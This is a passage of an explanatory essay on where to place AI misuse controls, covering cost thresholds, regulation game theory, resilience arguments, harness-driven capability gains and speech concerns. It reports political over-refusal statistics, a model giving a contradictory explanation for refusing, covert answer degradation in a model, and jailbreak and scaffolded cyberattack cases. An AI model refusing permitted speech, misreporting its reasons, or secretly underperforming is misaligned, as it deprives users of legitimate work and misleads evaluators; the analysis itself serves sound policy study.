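People who accept the formula can still disagree about the values to put into it. Rescorla (2026) considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, which implies that k is small for the people most able to do damage. If k were 0.001 in the epidemic example, the threshold would rise from 2 in a million to about 1 in 1,000. A block might still be worthwhile for a few very suspicious requests, but it would be much harder to justify for ordinary virology.

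The value of k also depends on the barriers outside the model. If DNA suppliers would stop nine out of ten attacks anyway, the developer's block can prevent at most a tenth of the harm. Someone who trusts those suppliers will see less need for a control on the model, even if they are just as worried about epidemics.

C also varies widely. A refusal may be a small nuisance for a curious student, but it might be a hundred times worse for the physician with a poisoned patient. With C at 100, the threshold in the epidemic example rises to about 2 in 10,000. A fallback to a decent older model lowers C, because each mistaken block then does less harm. Verifying a user's profession changes p instead.

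H is usually the least reliable estimate. Nobody has measured the harm from an AI-assisted epidemic, and a guess ten times higher lowers the threshold to about a tenth. A large enough H could seem to justify blocking almost anything, so p needs to be estimated just as carefully. In the epidemic example, if only one asker in ten million means harm, the loss from blocking is about twenty times the harm it prevents.

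### Why a rule for downstream firms alone can backfire

The calculation includes everybody's losses, but a company mostly considers its own. How much it spends on safety depends partly on whether it can leave that expense to others. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study this problem as a game between a firm that makes a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular market, as the medical software company does. "Safety" is a single number covering any investment that makes harm less likely or less severe, including filters and refusal training. The firms also invest in performance.

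The game runs in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the finished product or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest.
3. The downstream firm sees that decision and adds its own investment. It can't reduce what the developer provided.
4. The product earns more if it is safer and performs better, and the firms share the revenue. If either firm refuses to take part, both get nothing.

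In the paper's basic example, the firms split the revenue equally and each firm's costs rise with the square of what it adds. If d is the developer's safety investment and s is the safety of the finished product, the profits from safety are:

developer: ½s − d²

downstream firm: ½s − (s − d)²

With no rule, each firm contributes 0.25, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product ends up with a safety level of 0.5.

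Suppose the regulator now requires downstream firms to reach 0.4, a level the product already exceeds. The developer can now earn more by investing nothing. If it did so without the rule, the downstream firm would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit from safety would fall from 0.1875 to 0.125. With the rule, the downstream firm must reach 0.4 alone, and the developer makes 0.2. So the developer stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any downstream minimum above 0.375 and below 0.5 makes the product less safe.

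The table applies the same formulas to several rules. Total profits include 0.1875 for each firm from performance, which these rules don't affect.

| Rule | Developer's safety investment | Downstream firm adds | Finished safety | Developer's total profit | Downstream firm's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
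| Downstream minimum of 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Developer minimum of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Developer minimum of 0.5 and product minimum of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares the problem to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, knowing that the restaurants will have to catch any problems.

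When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both firms, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they would with no rule. A promise alone can't achieve this, because once the developer has invested 0.5, the downstream firm earns more by adding only 0.25, and a developer that foresees this will hold back too. A binding rule lets each firm invest without worrying that the other will take advantage of it.

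Regulating both firms can still backfire. With minimums of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the product, the developer would cut its investment to 0.1 and the product would finish at 0.45, still worse than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues found that a rule on the developer alone never backfires in their game, but in this example it lowers the developer's profit.

They also proved that some weak downstream rule will backfire whenever costs follow this general pattern and both firms would have invested in safety and performance without the rule. Letting the firms bargain over the revenue didn't remove the effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, analyses a simpler game with safety alone and indicates that the range of harmful rules is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. In the 2026 simulations with bargaining,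 however, the rules that backfired occupied a narrow range and reduced safety modestly, while rules that benefited both firms were more common.

All of this is theoretical. Laufer and colleagues didn't fit the game to any real law or company, and they say it shows what can happen rather than what policymakers should do. They suggest that Amazon's use of delivery contractors may be a parallel. Investigations documented fatal crashes involving these contractors and strict Amazon policies that put them under pressure, while Amazon said the contractors were responsible. The comparison is at best an analogy, because the contractors work under a large body of existing employment law.

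The main analysis is simplified to one developer and one downstream firm. With several competing developers, downstream firms could choose the safest model, which might discourage free-riding. The game also assumes a regulator can measure safety and penalise anyone who falls short. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor who testified alongside Harris, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that this would require indicators that outsiders can verify. She warned that a law that divides responsibility badly could make violations impossible to prove.

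Supporters of downstream controls can fairly reply that the result counts only against weak rules. A downstream minimum of 0.6 makes the product safer, although the downstream firm pays for the whole improvement. In the basic example, a minimum above 0.75 would drive that firm out of the market unless the developer contributed more.

The game also treats the two firms' safety efforts as interchangeable, so the downstream firm can always make up for a careless developer if it spends enough. That is reasonable for some hazards. The medical software company can catch bad summaries by having a physician approve each one. But it can't remove knowledge of pathogens from a model it only rents. Where Harris is right that a danger comes irreducibly from the model, no downstream firm can make up for a developer that cuts back on safety, however much it spends.

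## The argument that misuse should be stopped outside the model

A downstream firm can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model it only rents. The developer is limited too, because much of what makes a request dangerous is context the model doesn't have. In a 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, used this point to argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

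### Why a phishing email looks like any other email

Their argument has three steps:

1. Whether a piece of text or code does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. A person who means harm can keep that plan from the model.
3. A control on the model must then treat a harmful request and its harmless twin alike, so it either lets misuse through or refuses a great deal of honest work.

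Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click. Only the web page or attachment is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to either. In small tests of their own, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. They argue that to prevent a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, including marketing emails.

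A better classifier wouldn't help, because the information it needs isn't in the request. Suppose 1,000 people ask for such an email in the same words, and ten of them are phishers. A classifier that reads only the request can't pick out the ten, so if it blocks 90% of the requests, it will stop about nine phishers and 891 honest people. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but a phisher doesn't need a jailbreak to get an ordinary email.

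Engineers in older fields also judge safety in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced AI models, by contrast, typically covers dangers that don't depend on the application, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb.

The AI Snake Oil essay extends the argument to disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The essay cites research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. A would-be bioterrorist can find a lot of information online, and the harder work is obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the result.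 Most of the questions they might ask a model would be about synthetic biology in general, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped.

The biology example is weaker than the phishing one. A phisher's request may match a marketer's word for word. But someone building a biological weapon will probably have to ask about a dangerous pathogen or how to spread it, and few other people ask that. Blocking those questions wouldn't guarantee that the model never helps, but it could be worthwhile if it prevented even a few very large harms.

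### Outputs that are harmful in any context

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children because such images are harmful however they are used. They make the same exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. A model can recognise both without context, so it makes sense to train it to refuse to produce them.

They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as a further exception, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the subject consented. A model can refuse such images only by refusing all intimate imagery. They still think this is worthwhile, and many developers do it, but refusing all emails would be much harder to justify.

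This correction helps supporters of model-level controls. If a blanket refusal can be right even when the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then the model's lack of context doesn't settle where a control belongs. The value of the harmless requests also matters. A developer might reason similarly about instructions for making a virus spread more easily. A few researchers have legitimate reasons to ask, but they could apply for verified access, and almost everybody else can do without the instructions. This reasoning is close to Cullen O'Keefe's view that the best place to intervene varies from case to case.

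Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, argue for treating capability control separately from alignment. In their account, alignment often depends on context and people's preferences, while capability control sets hard limits on what a model may do, which should hold even when someone deliberately tries to get past them. Hard limits suit outputs that are harmful in nearly every context, which emails are not.

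### What the developer can see

The model may know very little about the person asking for an email, but the company that runs it can look at everything the account has asked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is far easier to work out afterwards whether an account has broken the rules than to judge each request as it arrives, because the account may have made hundreds of requests and investigators can sometimes use the attack itself as evidence of intent. The risk of suspension or prosecution might also deter misuse. In 2024, however, Narayanan and Kapoor had no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

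Account monitoring is a model-level control in the broad sense, since the developer applies it wherever people use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object mainly to relying on the model to judge one request at a time, and much less to the developer taking action.

AI agents also change the phishing example. The 2024 essay assumes that a person takes the email from the model and adds the malicious link elsewhere. An attacker might now ask an agent to find targets, write the emails, build the fake log-in page and collect the passwords. All the missing context would then be in one session, where the developer could run classifiers on it. The attacker could hide the plan again by splitting the work between several accounts or several companies' models, but this would make using an agent less convenient.

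Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that a model could judge intent better if it had extensive access to a user's personal information. But that access would create new ways for private data to leak, and it would break a basic rule of computer security, that each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objects to model-level controls because models are general-purpose tools. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen will never be used to do harm. When someone commits a crime with such a tool, the law ordinarily punishes the criminal, not the toolmaker. Howard wanted lawmakers to likewise regulate risky uses of AI instead of its development. In his view, a developer could prevent all misuse of a model only by withholding the full version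 from everyone and offering a narrow, tightly controlled service.

Supporters of model-level controls need only show that a control reduces harm by enough to outweigh its drawbacks, even if it can't guarantee against misuse. The comparison with a pen also fits a model whose weights are published better than one that a company runs on its own servers. A pen maker never sees what its customers write, but a company hosting a model processes every request and can close a customer's account.

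Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The cyberattacks of summer 2026 are hard to reconcile with this claim, because the models involved were unreleased and their developers were testing them.

### Measuring what a model adds

If defences outside the model do most of the work, the important question about a new model is how much harm it would add once those defences have acted. Narayanan and Kapoor helped to write a framework for assessing this marginal risk. Roughly,

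marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals send 1,000 convincing phishing emails a day without the model and would send 3,000 with it, and email filters catch 95% of them. The model would add 2,000 emails a day, but only 100 of those would reach an inbox. If engineers improved the filters to catch 99%, only 20 would.

Using the framework, Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators found that open models added little risk when people used them to automate the search for software flaws, but substantial risk when people used them to generate intimate images without consent.

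The method depends heavily on the baseline. If each new model adds 10% to the risk that existed before it, ten releases will multiply the risk by about 2.6, although no single release looks alarming. Researchers can also measure too small a part of the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor praised an OpenAI study of biological threats for comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet. But the study covered only a few hours of searching for information, and a real attacker would also need a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

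### Defending the places where attacks land

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into defending what they call attack surfaces, the places where an attacker has to use a model's output to do damage. For phishing, these include the recipient's inbox and browser. An email scanner can examine the link or attachment, which was never given to the model, and it works equally well on emails that people wrote. On social media, platforms can detect and label bot accounts.

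This approach also changes the purpose of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Developers mostly use it to find dangerous answers and train them away. Narayanan and Kapoor say that somebody can always misuse a model, so testers should instead find out what attackers will soon be able to do. To give defenders early warning, a team might try to build a complete attack that gathers facts from a target's social media, writes a phishing email, takes over the account, steals data and covers its tracks. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead this work because a developer has little reason to look for an attack it can't prevent. Finding one would force the developer to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that could be used for hacking.

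Kapoor and Narayanan made a broader case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026. Their case rests on resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. One of their examples is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they used the tools too and had better access to the systems they were testing. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would also work against an attacker who used another model or none.

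But such defences have to be ready when an attack comes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that email filters took a couple of decades to become good. The filters could improve gradually because a missed email usually did limited damage and engineers could learn from it what to look for next. A new pathogen might not allow that kind of learning. A company that checks DNA orders against a list of known dangerous sequences could miss an unfamiliar one, and the disease might spread for months before anybody had a vaccine.

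Howard acknowledged that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but thought it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computing devices. Kapoor and Narayanan concede more in the Knight Institute essay. They recall that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and that US policy on resilience has been underwhelming.

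Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience, because they estimate that restricting the best models gives defenders at most a few months before comparable ones are widely available, whereas a hospital that has repaired its software stays better protected. A few months could be very useful if hospitals used them to make repairs. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider the defences hospitals have now, which may be much worse than the ones Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

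Security specialists disagree about how well defenders will cope. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe adds that attackers have had AI that writes convincing scam messages for a few years, and it hasn't completely changed how they work. Saxe therefore wants advanced cybersecurity capabilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

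Events in October 2026 tested that optimism. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of critical software flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting platform GitLab, that led people to call the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. The system seemed to Lambert to be working, with more people and resources going into repairs, but he expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. His account shows that defenders can mobilise quickly, though it is weaker evidence that a small hospital can.

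### Capability added after the developer's tests

Developers decide which controls a model needs largely by testing it before release. In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests are becoming less informative because other people can make a system more capable without improving the model inside it. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which has to run such tests itself.

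One method is to use more computing power for each answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers used a new technique of this kind. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

People can also build better software around the model. This software, called a scaffold or harness, controls how the model is used and gives it tools. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools including a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, which is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* describes how a Prague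 company used a much smaller and cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos that outsiders could verify.

Governments and a few others could add assets the developer never had, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times the training computation would have. They admit that the benefit of secret data is hard to estimate, because outsiders can't test it.

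A good harness costs much less than training a leading model, and anybody can copy one whose design is public. This could make falling back to an older model a weaker safeguard for developers, because a better harness might make that model more useful to an attacker.

The underlying model still limits what a harness can achieve, and many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that governance of models should continue alongside other measures. They worry that more people will be able to do dangerous things, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models. When a developer hosts its own model, each request from a harness still goes through the developer's servers, where classifiers and account monitoring can examine it. Harnesses therefore complicate testing before release more than monitoring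 afterwards.

Goemans and colleagues suggest improving the tests by asking what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, and by testing again as new techniques appear. A firm that sells a product much more capable than the model inside it, such as a coding assistant, would take some responsibility for its own testing and safeguards. Cloud companies might investigate when a surge in computing coincides with suspicious content, though privacy law and cost could make this impractical.

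### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They described AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control, and proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They now considered refusal training's weakness against misuse inherent and probably unfixable, though they thought the training could still hinder casual wrongdoers.

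The May 2026 Knight Institute essay on government intervention accepts that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. It also says that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. It calls Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release to cyberdefenders, important but insufficient.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised more of their position in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They think extra money would do more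 good in AI control (security measures for agents) than in alignment. They still recommend identifying specific risks and building defences against each.

These changes don't affect the argument about phishing, because the new duties mainly concern agents that a company runs itself, where the company has the context that the email-writing model lacks. But Kapoor and Narayanan also think it plausible that agents will upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, and they call for urgent action. If they are right, schools and hospitals have less time to prepare than the 2024 essay implied, and even a few months of restricted access would be more valuable.

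## The objection that controls censor speech and concentrate power

A few months of restricted access might give hospitals time to repair their software, but during that time a company would be deciding who may use a powerful tool and for what. Civil liberties critics object to this even if the company's filters rarely make mistakes. They can accept a block on instructions for making a pathogen and still worry about what else the developer, or a government with influence over it, could block the same way.

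### One refusal, many products

Suppose students in Brisbane want a flyer for a protest against the king of Thailand, and the model they use refuses to write it. They can write one themselves, but because the refusal comes from the model, it may also turn up in the word processor, campaign software and translation app that other companies have built on it. Supporters of model-level controls value this reach across products, but it also spreads refusals like this one.

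Users may not know that a restriction exists, because an answer that is weaker or leaves out an argument looks like any other answer. A reader can at least find that a book removed from a library is missing from the catalogue. The firm that built a product on the model may not know about the restriction either.

The technique also works on any subject, so a developer could train a classifier to block criticism of a ruling party the way Anthropic trains one to block weapons chemistry. *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »* (Guillaud, 2026) relays a warning from the journalist Arthur Holland Michel that the better AI gets at refusing to do harm, the better it will be at stifling ideas that threaten only the people who write the rules.

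### Why counting costs doesn't settle it

The threshold for blocking a single request, C / (C + kH), depends on an estimate of the harm, H. The people estimating the harm of political speech may be the people it criticises. An official who counts unrest as harm might put H at 10,000 for a protest flyer. With k at 0.5 and C at 1, the threshold would fall to about 2 in 10,000. If one in a thousand people who ask for a flyer means to start a riot, the risk is above that threshold, and everyone who asks would be refused.

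C is also incomplete, because it covers the loss to the person who asked but not the loss to the flyer's readers. One refusal may set the students back an hour. Thousands of refusals that all protect the same ruler could change what the public hears, even if nobody who asked lost very much.

Rights are supposed to limit what estimates of this kind can justify. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only by law, for certain aims, and as far as necessary. Judging what is necessary still involves weighing harms and benefits, but a law that only protects a leader from criticism fails without any weighing because its aim isn't allowed. The covenant binds states, while companies have a less enforceable responsibility, under United Nations principles on business and human rights, to avoid harming people's rights.

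This objection is weak against a narrow block on pathogen protocols, which serves the legitimate aim of preventing mass death and restricts almost no political debate. It is much stronger against blocks on vague categories such as "sensitive" or "harmful" content, which can easily include political opinions.

### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The most detailed evidence that refusals can follow political lines comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board reviews content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, which owns those services, funds the Board through an independent trust. The study included a Meta model, but Meta had no role in the research.

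In March 2026, the researchers sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

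The targets came from ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each jurisdiction, the researchers asked about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. They repeated every request five times, for a total of 14,000, and got 13,524 responses.

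They wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, where criticising any of these governments is legal. They also turned off the cloud providers' optional content filters to test the underlying models.

The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 14% for the permissive ones. After allowing for differences among models, jurisdictions and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions. The confidence interval ran from 2.75 to 27.1, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The models refused the other requests at nearly the same rate for both groups, declining 41% of the opinion requests and 92% to 94% of the violent ones.

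These averages hide large differences between models. The table shows eight of the ten.

| Model | Refused criticism, permissive jurisdictions | Refused criticism, restrictive jurisdictions | Refused violent material, all jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | over 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 91% |
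| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | over 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | over 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | over 97% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king. When it refused a flyer against Turkey's president, the explanation it gave was a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country", which its other answers contradict. The Board warns that a model's explanation of a refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

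The Board says it cannot determine the cause. The models might have picked up the pattern from their training data, from later training meant to make them safe or even-handed, from deliberate restrictions, or from a mixture of these. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study, published in Nature in May, that makes the first explanation plausible. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers think text shaped by governments can influence a model this way, although they found no evidence that any government had intended it.

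The models may have learned to treat certain subjects as sensitive whatever the law, because some of the Board's results are hard to explain as developers simply obeying foreign laws. Taiwan has strong speech protections, but its refusal rate was the fifth highest of the ten. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for criticism of Taiwanese authorities, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive countries. Turkey punishes such criticism, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against its president.

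If so, much of the pattern is an accident of training, and the study shows less about deliberate controls than its headline figures suggest. The students in Brisbane would still have no flyer, and to fix that the developer would have to intervene more, by testing for the pattern and training it out. The results for GPT-5.2, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash suggest that this is possible.

The study used few prompts, all in one language, and didn't test the chatbots most people use. Anthropic has also released several models newer than the two the Board tested.

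### When the answer takes the other side

A model can restrict speech without refusing. In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined six leading models' usage policies and responses to prompts. It found that broad, vague rules often led to undue restrictions. Some chatbots, for example, wouldn't write a Facebook post arguing against transgender women taking part in women's sports. When the think tank repeated the exercise in April 2025, some models had become more open.

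The third round appeared that October in *That Violates My Policies*, by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). For its chapter on measurement, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University used models to turn news headlines into opinion questions, rather than choosing prompts by hand as before. They then asked each system to answer every question both ways and write social media posts for each side.

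None of the systems refused. But when Greene and Shapiro asked for posts answering "no" to questions on 19 issues, the GPT and DeepSeek models wrote posts answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for "yes" posts, GPT answered "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. GPT tended to avoid arguing against free speech, while DeepSeek tended to avoid claiming that China was destabilising the Middle East.

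Greene and Shapiro attribute these differences mainly to the companies' design choices, because they think large commercial models probably learn from similar data. Some of the switches may be errors, since a model can easily misread an instruction to argue the negative side of a question. GPT-4o, the model that judged which side each post took, may also have made mistakes. But such errors wouldn't easily explain why the two systems balked at different subjects.

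Refusals fell to none over the three rounds, but because the method changed, this isn't reliable evidence of steady progress. Five months after the October report, the Oversight Board's researchers asked for protest flyers and got many refusals, which suggests that the refusal rate depends heavily on what testers ask for.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

The clearest case of a developer deliberately weakening answers without telling users involved requests about building frontier AI, not politics. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card (a document describing a model's testing and safeguards). Page 13 disclosed limits on requests about work such as preparing the main training run, connecting large numbers of chips and designing AI chips. Fable would keep answering these requests, but less effectively, instead of falling back to an older model with a notice.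 The card stated that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

Anthropic's own figure for the affected share of traffic was 0.03%, though some accounts put it at 0.05%. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage, in which Anthropic adds that this traffic would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect roughly 30% of it. Companies building AI probably send much more than average, so the true share may be lower, but the intervention could still have been far from rare for them.

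Researchers objected within hours. Sayash Kapoor raised a problem for independent evaluators, who can't tell whether a poor result means the model lacks the skill or a hidden safeguard weakened its answers.

Later results show how much safeguards can distort a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% with the safeguards active. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators could separate these figures because they could see which tasks had been diverted, whereas hidden limits would have left them with a single misleading average.

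Anthropic backed down on the evening of 10 June, apologising for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promising a visible fallback. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a company can aim an invisible one more narrowly.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Someone who sees a notice each time a request triggers the classifier can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. Without a notice, they don't know which wording worked. A developer that shows notices therefore has to block a wider range of requests around the subject it wants to restrict, including more harmless ones. Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives at first. But secrecy would have been a weak defence against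 the best-resourced rivals, who had read about the limits in the system card and could have compared Fable's answers with those of other models.

Making the limits visible didn't settle who should have the power to set them. Anthropic says in its revised *System Card* (2026) that it worries about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. The company also gave commercial and national-security reasons for the limits. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes it as wanting to protect the lead that the United States and its allies have in chips and the software that runs them. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models.

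Anthropic itself could still use its best model for AI research. Jeremy Howard argued that this would both advance the frontier and widen the imbalance of power (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). He proposed instead that the company with the top model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the claim that companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopoly.

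Others objected only to the secrecy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered it legitimate for a company to stop rivals from using its model to build their own, even if the motive is partly competitive. Nathan Lambert called the hidden limits "appalling" but accepted, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that visible filters for cybersecurity and biology were within Anthropic's power.

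The public learned about these limits because Anthropic disclosed them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that another company might not disclose them, and that it could aim similar changes at a political party, a demographic group or one person. A developer could publish admirable principles for training its model and then override them with a classifier while the model runs. Anthropic's principles for Claude include a promise of openness about any way in which Claude is not helping fully, and the hidden limits plausibly broke that promise. A government could also pressure a company that has built such a system to use it for other purposes.

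### Governments pulling in different directions

China's government has gone furthest in setting numerical targets for how often models refuse political questions. Companies use its 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, in the safety assessments they need before offering a chatbot to the public. The document requires providers to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The questions cover risks including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image. A national standard developed from the document took effect in November 2025.

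Providers must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A company that blocked every mention of politics would fail, so it has to build a fairly precise filter, using the same two measures, false negatives and false positives, that Anthropic uses for weapons.

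The standard may help explain why, in the Oversight Board's study, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a favourable answer every time it offered an opinion on China's authorities. But Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, both from American companies, refused to criticise restrictive governments about as often as DeepSeek's models did, and the standard can't explain that.

US President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models should not favour. A supplier can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as its instructions to the model.

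The order is much milder than the Chinese rules because it covers only government purchases and leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else. But maintaining a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts might change the model everyone uses. Officials would then have influenced what private citizens read without passing a law.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, went beyond purchasing and asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to "surreptitiously" produce "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) notes that all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical and says its idea of what consumers reasonably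 expect is amorphous. He thinks the Oversight Board's findings deserve more attention.

The Commission and Anthropic's critics are both concerned about secrecy, although the proposal would not clearly cover Fable's hidden limits, which weakened engineering help and had no obvious ideology. A rule against undisclosed interference could protect users, but letting officials decide which answers are ideologically distorted would give the government a new way to press for answers it likes.

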